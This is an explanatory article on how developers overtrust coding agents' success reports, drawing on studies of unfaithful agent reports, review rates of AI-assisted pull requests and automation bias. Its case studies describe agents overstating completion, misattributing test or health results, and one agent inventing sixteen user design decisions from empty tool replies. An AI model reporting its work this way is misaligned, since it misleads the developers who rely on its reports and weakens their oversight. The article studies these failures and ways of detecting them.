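# Developer overtrust in coding agents' success reports and the hidden defects it lets through

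## What a coding agent hands back, and when relying on it is overtrust

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software on a person's instructions. It runs a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a loop. The model edits files, runs commands, reads the results and repeats these steps until it reports that the task is finished. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are well-known examples. Earlier assistants only completed the line a programmer was typing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) excludes these assistants from its definition of an agent, which requires a system to plan and act on its own, using tools, towards a user's goal.

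When a coding agent stops, it hands back the changed code and an agent report, which is its own account of what it changed, checked and achieved. The report usually describes the work as successful. The developer can check the work before accepting it, or accept it based on the report. Overtrust means relying on an agent's work or report more than the evidence warrants. It does harm by letting in hidden defects, which are bugs, security flaws or missing behaviour that a team accepts into its codebase (all of a product's code) without anyone noticing.

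Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent's report has often become the main account of its work. Developers hand off a task and come back to a summary, and a later agent that picks up the job starts from the notes an earlier one left. The researchers sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents in public code projects. They found that 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the agent's own records contradict or do not support.

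### One task from request to release

A task begins with a request, such as one in a SWE-chat conversation where a developer reported errors about missing database tables and wanted an agent to fix them. Oversight can start before the agent does anything. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. They found people writing standing instructions for the agent, listing actions it may not take, and drafting a plan with it. A plan shows the intended design and the steps of the work, but not whether the agent will follow them. Even so, several interviewees judged the finished work largely by the quality of the plan.

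While the agent works, the developer can see each edit, each command with its output, and a running commentary on what the agent is doing and why. In the database task, the agent at this stage added calls to a routine that should have created the tables. Watching live gives the fullest view of the work that anyone gets, but the interviewees rarely did it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers had split their work into tasks that an agent finished quickly. That would not explain a lack of monitoring on longer jobs. The commentary can also be wrong. One interviewee estimated that the agent gave wrong reasons for its actions about a tenth of the time but always sounded confident.

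Automated tests run after the edits or alternate with them. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing tests show that the software gave the right answer in the cases somebody thought to test, but not that it works in other cases. Some interviewees nevertheless took passing tests to mean that the code was correct, because test results are quicker to read than code. One said that nobody would need to look at the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests.

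The agent also hands back its own report. In the database task, it reported that the new calls made sure the tables existed before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the developer complained, and found that it discarded every database instruction because each block of instructions began with a comment (a note for human readers). The agent had made the edit it described, but the edit had no effect. Such a report is a summary, and a reader has to open the available records to see what is behind it. Yang and colleagues suggest checking which outcome the records establish, under which conditions, and whether the evidence belongs to the version of the software that the report is about.

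In a team, the developer or agent next submits the changes as a pull request, a proposal for others to review before anyone merges it into the shared codebase. A reviewer sees a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, a description, and the test results. The comparison covers only what changed, so the reviewer has to think of what is missing. Some problems are easier to see in the pull request than in the agent's report. In another SWE-chat task, an agent updating an existing pull request combined the two versions of the code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded to the project's main repository, but the pull request drew on the contributor's separate copy. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. In "vibe coding", where people describe what they want and barely review the code, nobody may be checking the pull request.

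After the merged code is released to users, an automatic health check shows whether the running system responds. This result, too, can be accurate but apply to the wrong version of the code. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that uploaded a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the old version, which was still running because the new one had not started.

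The developer in the database task restarted the server immediately, so the fault appeared in the same conversation. If the developer had not restarted it until a release, the fault would have been a hidden defect.

### Trust and reliance

Accepting an agent's work is different from trusting the agent, but research on programming tools has often conflated the two. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object to studies that use how often developers accept generated code as a measure of trust. Several of those studies have co-authors from companies with an interest in the tools' adoption. Of the 58 recent papers they reviewed from leading software-engineering conferences and journals, all of which mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three defined the word. In psychology and philosophy, trust is an attitude, roughly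 a belief that the other party will perform, together with a willingness to be exposed if it does not. Reliance is an action. A developer with a deadline may merge code she distrusts, and another may trust an agent completely but still read every line because his employer requires it.

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) introduced much of the vocabulary for misplaced reliance. They define misuse as relying on a machine inappropriately and disuse as rejecting what it can do, and note that reliance comes in degrees. Baltes and colleagues adopt their idea of calibration, the match between a person's trust and the machine's real capabilities, in which overtrust leads to misuse and too little trust leads to disuse. Some trust is unavoidable, because Lee and See observe that it guides reliance wherever complexity makes full understanding impractical, as is the case with most software.

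Philosophers call trust justified when it rests on evidence that a person had good reason to accept, and well-grounded when it matches the facts. Baltes and colleagues give the example of someone who receives reports that overstate performance, and whose trust is therefore justified but not well-grounded. A developer new to agents is in roughly the same position after receiving many confident success reports, with no way yet of knowing how often they are wrong. Once the developer has caught a few false reports, that trust becomes harder to justify.

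Overtrust, as defined above, concerns reliance, so the developer with the deadline can overtrust an agent while privately doubting it. Asking how she feels about the agent would miss this, but it would show in what she merged and what she checked before merging.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

Checking takes time, and a developer who checked everything would lose much of what the agent saves. Let p be the chance that the report is wrong in a way that matters, L the cost of finding the defect later, and C the cost of checking now. Skipping the check is reasonable when

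p × L < C

because the left-hand side is what skipping costs on average. Take p = 0.10, L = 10 hours and C = 0.5 hours. Skipping then costs 0.10 × 10 = 1 hour per task on average against half an hour for the check, so checking pays. Now suppose that the developer believes p to be 0.02. On that belief skipping costs only 0.2 hours, and the developer skips. The true average cost is still one hour, so the mistaken belief loses half an hour per task, provided that the check would have caught the defect. With these costs the break-even point is p = 0.05, which means that a developer who merely halves the true figure is already at the edge.

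The loss is hard to notice because a developer who skips the check comes out half an hour ahead in nine tasks out of ten, and nine and a half hours behind in the tenth. A run of good results is also weak evidence that the reports are reliable. If one report in ten is wrong, ten reports in a row will still all be right about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and a developer who never checks will count a wrong report as right until the defect surfaces.

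If a check finds only a share q of the defects, it is worth doing when p × q × L exceeds C. In the example, a half-hour check that finds fewer than half of the defects is a waste of time. So the choice of check matters as much as the decision to check. In the database task, rereading the report would have taken almost no time but found nothing. Restarting the server was also quick, and it exposed the fault immediately.

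The loss L varies enormously. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Resolving one took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, with a median under six minutes. The recorded time excludes the developer's own reading and typing, so the total was higher. For losses of that size, a half-hour check would take more time than it saved even if a third of all reports were wrong. The check is worth the time when it catches defects that would otherwise spread further. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seem to roughly follow this logic. One was content to let agents run unsupervised on demonstration projects, and another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system.

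Baltes and colleagues suggest that developers may still set L too low because defects surface late and the cost often falls on someone else: the reviewer, the security team, the users, or whoever inherits the code after its author has left the company. Suppose that only two of the ten hours fall on the developer. The developer's expected loss is then 0.10 × 2 = 0.2 hours, so skipping the check is in the developer's own interest even with a perfect estimate of p, while the organisation's expected loss is unchanged. Rewarding throughput also encourages skipping. Baltes and colleagues also describe "trust laundering", in which developers who have little faith in the agent rely on the surrounding tests and reviews to catch its errors. That can be sound, since those safeguards do lower p × L. But if the reviewer also relies on the tests, and the agent wrote them, the confidence may be less justified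 than anyone supposes.

### Automation bias and complacency

The rule treats skipping a check as a decision, but research on people who supervise machines suggests that they often skip checks without deciding to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research. Complacency means monitoring an automated task too loosely, and it sets in when other work competes for the person's attention. Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error) or to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong (a commission error). A developer makes an omission error by never looking for a fault because the report mentions none, and a commission error by announcing a fix to customers because the report incorrectly read "deployed".

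Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias, which also affects teams. The review predates coding agents by more than a decade, so applying it to them is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because a developer who starts an agent in order to do something else has created the competing workload. If the findings carry over, telling developers to review carefully will not achieve much.

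The interviews offer some direct support. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of automation bias when developers worked with unfamiliar material. One developer said they usually had to trust the model about libraries (ready-made code from elsewhere) that were new to them. Another had shipped a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". In the rule's terms, deference was strongest where q was probably lowest. A third developer gave two agents the same prompt and took agreement as a sign of safety, which is reasonable only to the extent that the two agents don't make the same mistakes.

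### Agentic sycophancy

Some false success reports may come from agentic sycophancy, an agent's tendency to act or report in ways that win the user's approval. Training could produce this tendency. AI companies adjust their models partly on ratings of the models' answers, given by people or by software that imitates their judgement. A rater who doesn't run the code will tend to score a message saying that a feature works above one admitting that the last part is unfinished, so training makes the claim of success more likely whether or not it is true. Yang and colleagues relay a related suspicion, that current rewards favour completion over faithful reporting, and treat it as a hypothesis still to be tested. They do cite one neighbouring case, in which Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the output of software tools, learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from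 an automatic judge without making it more accurate. None of this identifies the cause of any particular false report. The agent in the database task could have written the same sentence because it had overlooked the comments. Another agent in SWE-chat reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten, an error that can hardly have pleased anyone. To separate approval-seeking from plain error, a researcher would have to keep the work the same, vary what the user appears to hope for, and see whether the report changes.

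## What agents' reports get wrong

Much of the evidence on agents' reports comes from developers who let a tool record their sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the source of the database task, collects such sessions from public projects. The developers had installed Entire, a program that logs each session with a coding agent and links it to the code they saved. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. People who install such a tool are early adopters, and the collection leaves out private company code, so its figures may not carry over to ordinary workplaces. A language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or higher on a 100-point scale of success, although users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of their turns.

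To find claims that were wrong with little doubt, Yang and colleagues started from a list in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Tang, Chen and colleagues had used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. Yang and colleagues took 1,221 entries about agents misreporting their own work and kept those where the agent, once challenged, admitted the claim was wrong or corrected it, which left 395 claims.

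An admission proves little by itself, because an agent inclined to please may also confess to mistakes it did not make. To guard against this, the researchers compared each claim with the agent's own records of commands, outputs and edits. They set aside 56 claims they could not settle from the records and sorted the other 339 into categories. Two researchers did the sorting independently, and their agreement averaged 0.757 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the 339 claims may be true, because a claim can count as unfaithful merely for going beyond the records.

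### What the false claims were about

| Category | Claims | Share of 339 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent announces more finished or working software than the records establish |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent gets a number, an action or a check result wrong |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent presents a guess as the cause, or states a false rule about how a tool behaves |
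| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong place or version |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

In 110 of the claims that overstated success, the agent declared a job complete when part of it was missing. One user wanted a dropdown list of domains on a web page. The agent changed the form and the server code behind it, the software built without errors, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries inline still used plain text boxes.

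In another 71 claims, agents promised behaviour under conditions that the code did not handle. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. The page's requests still set the limit to 100, so the new default never applied.

In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole task had succeeded. One agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program that normally loads it, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. The database task in the previous section is another example, because the agent took its new calls as proof that the tables would exist.

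The smaller categories can mislead a developer just as badly. One agent ran Biome, a tool that checks for formatting errors and common mistakes, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed how many files Biome had checked and that it had applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run found a formatting error. In a task about silent audio, a helper agent suggested that one browser component might not be receiving sound. The main agent then reported that component as the cause, although nobody had run a test that could single it out.

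The 69.3% share describes only claims that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users quickly find out when a feature that the agent called finished does not work, but they have much less reason to object to a wrong explanation of software that works. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of these.

### Two false reports with real work behind them

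The agent that reported "Done" after 225 passing tests had uploaded the combined code to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's own copy, known as a fork. A pull request follows one branch, or named line of changes, in one copy of the code. The upload created a similarly named branch in the wrong copy, so the pull request was not updated, and none of the agent's steps produced an error.

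When the user questioned the report, the agent looked up which branch it had been using and uploaded again under the name it expected the pull request to follow. The pull request did not change. Eventually the agent worked out that the branch belonged to the fork, connected to the fork and uploaded the combined code there. It then checked the pull request and confirmed that it contained the new code and could merge cleanly. The agent would have found the problem if it had checked the pull request before reporting "Done".

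In the "deployed and healthy" case, the healthy result came from the version that the fix should have replaced. Each saved version of the code has its own identifier, and the message about the healthy release contained the older version's identifier. Someone had to compare it with the fix's identifier to catch the error.

In either case, a suspicious developer who opened the records would have found real evidence. The 225 tests ran and passed, the upload went through, and the production system was healthy. Anyone who looks for an invented test run will discover that it never happened, but here, checking whether the agent ran the tests would have made its report more believable. The tests did not show where the agent uploaded the code, and the health result had no bearing on the fix. To think of asking about these, a reader has to know that a pull request can follow a fork, or that a deployment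 can lag behind an upload. The agent need not have intended to mislead in either case.

Yang and colleagues propose that agents state which version they checked, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. For the plugin, the agent would report that it started in 19 milliseconds with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried starting it in the real program. The proposal seems sensible, but they have not tested whether such reports would help developers make better decisions.

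### What a challenge costs

A minority of long cases raises the averages given earlier for sorting out a challenged claim (4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of agent time). The medians were 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, while in the longest tenth of cases the agent worked for more than 32 minutes. Agents made about 35 tool calls per case on average, because the work often involved much more than correcting a sentence. In the pull request case, for example, the agent still had to deliver the code.

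Users were also unhappier than usual in these cases. A language model labelled the emotion in 849 of their messages and in 849 messages from other SWE-chat sessions, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Dissatisfaction appeared in 40.28% of the messages about false claims and 17.90% of the others. Excluding the messages that first raised the objection narrows the gap to about 13 percentage points. Some of the dissatisfaction may have come from the broken software itself rather than the agent's false claims about it.

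These figures leave out every claim that nobody challenged. Some of those claims were harmless, but others may have let in hidden defects, and conversation logs would not show the harm those defects did later. The figures therefore cover only the fortunate case, in which the person who delegated the work noticed the problem while the agent was still available to fix it.

### How often reports contain an unfaithful claim

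To estimate how common the problem is without relying on complaints, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one complete report from each where possible. They had 435 reports after excluding sessions without one, texts that were not work reports, and texts they could not classify. One researcher checked each report's claims against the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgements. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test.

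The 37% given earlier (37.24%) is 162 of these reports. Of those, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Since 100 of the 162 (62%) had more than one, a developer who catches one false claim in a report has good reason to read the rest closely.

Counting claims instead of reports gives a lower rate. The researchers later tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and their published scores imply that about 484 of those claims, roughly one in five, were unfaithful. The researchers say the 37% describes only their sample, and they make no estimate for all of SWE-chat. They did not count a claim as unfaithful if the records could not settle it, so the true rate in the sample may be somewhat higher.

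In their study of 20,574 sessions, Tang and colleagues used a model to find 29,896 possible cases of an agent going against a developer's instructions or intentions. A second pass removed nearly half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts judged 93% of a random 200 of these to be genuine. Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of the 16,118, or about 3,640 cases. Even if each of these came from a different session, they would affect fewer than 18% of sessions.

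The gap between 18% and 37% suggests that many unfaithful claims pass without comment, as expected given how lightly some developers check. It is only a rough measure of how many, because Tang and colleagues' sessions came largely from agents built into code editors and went back to 2024, while Yang and colleagues counted small errors that a developer might have noticed but not mentioned.

Asking an agent to check its work again may not uncover a defect. In one of the cases, a developer asked for an item-by-item confirmation that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that it had checked the documentation and the code and run the software, and that all ten parts were in place. The developer's next message contained an error, because the program had tried to use a database column that did not exist.

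Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of these episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This may not mean that agents became less honest, because episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message over the same period. Command-line sessions also became more common in the later months, and command-line agents had a higher share of misreporting than agents in code editors (26.66% against 20.36%). When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

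### Why 2% and 37% can both hold

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found a much lower rate. The AI research lab studied about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from its own work. It reported that agents severely misrepresented their success in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from the lab, or about 1% of the two sets combined.

Most of the difference from 37% comes from counting only severe cases. Transluce defined overselling as messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the records supported. Claude Opus 5, a language model, checked each session for it. The model found some overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, close to Yang and colleagues' figure, but rated only a small fraction of it severe.

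A severe case had to be flagrant, such as inventing a result or continuing to overclaim after a rebuke, or have serious consequences, such as putting an untested change into production. In one such case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions through a question tool, but the tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent wrote down a specific choice for each one, saved the file as a record of the user's decisions and presented a summary of them. A second model argued against every severe verdict, and a case counted only if the transcript gave strong evidence of severity, so the 1.8% is likely conservative.

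Ordinary overselling was milder. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page, which required a login. It had some grounds for the claim, because it had added the link to the code and the release had succeeded. The user could also check the link by looking at the menu. The "Done" report would probably not count as severe either, because the agent had uploaded real work and the misplaced branch did no damage.

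The 34.7% and 37.24% figures are close, which is mildly reassuring, but both come from SWE-chat, so they confirm each other less than figures from separate populations would. The two studies' definitions also differ in ways that may partly cancel out. Transluce judged each session by its worst moment, which raises the count, but excluded claims where an accurate report would have been hard to give. Yang and colleagues looked at only one report per session but counted wrong explanations, whether or not they made the work look better than it was.

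Only 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions contained any overselling, which is harder to reconcile with either figure. The reason is unknown because the people, tasks and mix of models all differed from those in SWE-chat, and Transluce did not run the same tasks in both settings. A team that wants to know how far to trust its own agents would do better to sample their reports than to rely on either number.

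The chance p that a report is wrong in a way that matters lies somewhere between the 2% and the 37%, and it depends on what the developer is about to do with the report. If p were 1.8%, a perfect half-hour check of every report would be justified only if the average loss from a wrong report were above about 28 hours. If p were 37%, that threshold would fall to about 1.3 hours, but most of the claims behind the 37% probably cause much smaller losses.

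### Checking reports automatically

Having another language model check an agent's work may not reliably catch false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this on customer-service tasks where a database shows whether the agent did the job. Agents had claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail ones. Advani asked five models to tell those transcripts from real successes, and the best result was 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the model also received the full task specification. The models gave transcripts with confident phrases higher marks for completion whether or not the agent had finished the task. They could see the tool outputs, and a checklist did not help.

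FaithDetector, a program that Yang and colleagues built on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, reads a complete report and the record of the session up to that point, and picks out the claims it can check. It then looks for the part of the record relevant to each claim, using the four categories as a guide. For a completion claim, it checks whether the work covers everything claimed. For a health result, it checks whether the result belongs to the version in question. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence and reasons. The researchers withheld everything that happened after the report, so the program could not use a user's complaint as evidence.

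They compared FaithDetector with the same model given the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, against 59.71% for the simple request, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, against 78.75%. Its macro-F1, a score averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, against 80.42%. By these rates, FaithDetector missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 42 of the 1,872 faithful ones, while the simple request missed 195 and wrongly flagged 78.

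FaithDetector correctly flagged a report that described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The saved code had a "Load more" button instead, a difference the simple request had not flagged. In another case, FaithDetector raised a false alarm about a report that installing a project's libraries had created a particular file. Installation normally creates that file, and the annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked that the file existed. Too many false alarms like this could teach developers to ignore the warnings.

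The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the four categories, because the simple request also lacked the instruction to check claim by claim. It also does not show why FaithDetector did so much better than Advani's judges, which were older models working on different tasks. The researchers' annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its scores. FaithDetector reads records without running the software, so it can miss faults that do not appear in them.

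Yang and colleagues want reviewers to use the detector as an aid and make the decisions themselves. They have not yet tested whether its alarms change what people accept. They also warn that rewarding agents for passing the detector during training might teach them to write reports that get past it but are no more accurate.

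## How closely developers check agent-written code, and how well they understand it

How often developers read the code an agent wrote is harder to measure than how often the agent's reports are wrong, because reading leaves few traces. Researchers have asked developers about their habits, counted the reviews recorded in public projects, and tested how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them.

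### What developers say they check

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 heavy users of coding agents. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. In hour-long video calls, the developers described what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and they talked most about reviewing finished code. One reviewed it like a colleague's work, looking over the whole change, then going to the most important parts and then fixing smaller things. Another said that agent code added to an established product sometimes got a stricter review than a person's code would.

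Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these habits are. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 current users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The researchers recruited people through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. The sample does not represent developers in general. Half of the respondents used agents daily, and the median respondent had used them for a year.

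About half of the developers (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. When reviewing, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected the line-by-line changes (the diff), 38% relied on automated tests and 21% relied on another developer. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These self-reports probably overstate how careful the reviews were, since few developers like to admit to careless approval.

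Reading the code also doesn't show everything an agent does. Many agents ask permission before running a command, opening a file or contacting an outside service. An agent that deletes a database or sends a password to another website may leave no trace in the code, so the developer's only chance to stop it is when the request appears. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action. The share of respondents who often approved requests without looking closely ranged from 21% for reading secret or sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

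Among respondents who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, against 67% of everyone else, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some of these approvals will have been sensible, because many commands are routine. But respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way. Of these respondents, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, against 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that experienced users may have moved their attention from approving requests to watching the agent and interrupting it, which would make the habit less alarming, but they did not measure this.

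### Why checking thins

The most basic difficulty in checking agent-written code is that the developer did not write it. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described their understanding of such code as "very surface level" and had spent a surprisingly long time changing a font size, because they first had to work out how the code fitted together. Another compared code to handwriting, which is much quicker to read when it is one's own. In the survey, 59% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, the highest figure for any of the ten supervision tasks listed.

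A 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, long before coding agents, found that understanding the change was the hardest part of reviewing a colleague's code. The colleague could usually explain it, but a person who submits agent-written code may understand it no better than the reviewer does.

Developers also have much more code to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, followed 337 regular contributors to public AI projects. The median contributor submitted about 6,300 changed lines in the first quarter of 2024 and about 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. Checking the code as thoroughly as before would mean reading nearly three times as much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Some of the interviewees gave agents small tasks to keep each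 change short enough to read.

When a developer asks an agent to fix a fault, the agent may also alter other parts of the code, so two of the interviewees felt they had to review the whole change again. Their worry has some basis, because 51% of the survey's respondents had stepped in when an agent changed more than they had asked for. In the earlier example, a check took half an hour and skipping it lost an hour on average, so a developer who reads everything once and then again after each of three fixes spends two hours to avoid an average loss of one. Rereading only the corrected part would take less time, but it would miss changes elsewhere.

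These demands help explain why some of the interviewees took passing tests as proof that the code worked, although several recognised that this works only if the tests are good. Others skimmed function names for anything out of place, or asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through the change. Skimming can catch a missing or unnecessary piece, but it is poorly suited to finding faults inside sensibly named functions. In the survey, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

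Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. That seems fair to the developers, but it does not establish how much each shortcut misses. Wu and colleagues also found that respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others, or who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand. The correlations were weak (about 0.21 and 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and they do not show which came first.

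### What public pull requests show

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared pull requests that people made with and without a coding agent in the same public GitHub projects over the same period. Among merged pull requests, 79.0% of those made with an agent had no review or comment from any person other than the author, compared with 19.8% of those made without one.

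They also divided the authors by code ownership, meaning how much of the project's code each person had been the last to edit before the project's first AI-assisted pull request. The table gives the share of merged pull requests with no outside review or comment, and the average time to merge. The percentages for each group and the overall times are calculated from Gao and colleagues' published counts and averages.

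| Author's earlier ownership | No outside review, with agent | No outside review, without agent | Time to merge, with agent | Time to merge, without agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of owners | 60.7% | 14.7% | 1.03 days | 2.32 days |
| Lower half of owners | 57.5% | 23.0% | 0.62 days | 1.82 days |
| None | 86.8% | 23.0% | 0.18 days | 3.68 days |
| All authors | 79.0% | 19.8% | 0.41 days | 3.08 days |

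Without agents, newcomers waited longest for their pull requests to be merged and received the most reviews. With agents, their pull requests were merged after about four hours on average, usually with no comments from anyone else. Projects also accepted a larger share of agent-assisted pull requests from newcomers (84.8%) than from established owners (about 73%).

Gao and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they suspect that people use agents for small, easy jobs, which need less review. Many of these "newcomers" may also already have had ties to the project. GitHub lets only people with the right permission merge code, and a four-hour average with no discussion looks like authors merging their own work. Some may have joined the team recently, and others may have used more than one username, which the researchers did not try to match.

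The 79.0% shows that usually no second person left a record of looking at the code. The person who opened the pull request may still have read it, since reading it beforehand leaves no record and the researchers excluded people's comments on their own pull requests. When the agent's own account opened the pull request, the researchers counted the person who had asked for the work as someone other than the author, and only 1.7% of the merged ones lacked human feedback. The absence of a second reader matters for hidden defects because a 2014 study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues linked participation in code review to the number of defects found after release.

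### Why a review gap can vanish with a different average

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories (project code collections) from 224 organisations prominent in AI. They identified AI-assisted pull requests from the signatures that tools leave in the code's history, the accounts of known agents, and the branch names that some tools use. These marks are easily lost, so the share they identified as AI-assisted in the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests, is a minimum. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than the author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

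About 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use had such a review in both 2024 and 2026. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

The first method pools all the pull requests, so a project that merges thousands counts for far more than one that merges dozens. The second calculates a review rate for each project and then averages the rates, weighting each project by its number of core contributors. For example, if a project with 50 core contributors reviews 80 of its 100 AI-assisted pull requests and another with five reviews 150 of its 300, the pooled rate is 230 out of 400, or 57.5%. The weighted rate is (50 × 80% + 5 × 50%) / 55, or about 77%, because most of the core contributors work on the project that reviews a larger share of its pull requests.

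Bodkin and colleagues' monthly data follow this pattern. In February 2026, the pooled review rates were 61.9% for AI-assisted pull requests and 79.8% for others, while the weighted rates were 74.6% and 76.3%. The pooled gap therefore seems to come largely from projects that merge a lot of AI-assisted code for the number of people they have. In the projects where most core contributors work, reviewers looked at AI-assisted pull requests about as often as other pull requests.

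The weighted averages are the better guide to whether using agents makes established teams stop reviewing, and they give little sign that it does. For concerns about defects, the pooled averages are more useful, because a fault in an unreviewed pull request gets into the codebase regardless of how few people run the project.

Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter into a separate group, which they call fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. The label is based only on volume, so some of these accounts may not use AI.

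In both studies, about 80% of pull requests without AI had some outside attention. For AI-assisted pull requests, the share was 21% in Gao and colleagues' data and mostly between 60% and 80% in Bodkin and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues did not separate out very prolific accounts, and their AI-assisted group held nearly 24,000 pull requests from only 1,797 people. A minority of people quickly merging their own work could therefore account for much of the difference, though nobody has tested this. Gao and colleagues' figure of 79.0% without outside attention should not be taken as the rate for agent-assisted work in general.

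A review can also be very brief. Bodkin and colleagues found that in early 2024, reviewers left about four comments on specific lines per thousand changed lines in the pull requests that people reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for the rest. Some of the rest probably contained undetected AI code, which would help explain why both rates fell.

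The drop in comments per line does not prove that reviewers care less. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before while the amount of code nearly tripled, the rate would fall to about 35% of its earlier level. Automated reviewers may also catch small problems before a person looks. In either case, people comment less on each line that enters the codebase, and the steady 80% review rate does not show this.

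### Understanding the code afterwards

Review records cannot show whether anyone understood the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding in 54 computer science students from two American colleges. Each had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with two symbols placed per turn. Half used an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each change. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

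The study compared two kinds of AI help, and no participants worked without AI. The researchers chose the chatbot partly because participants told to avoid AI often use it anyway.

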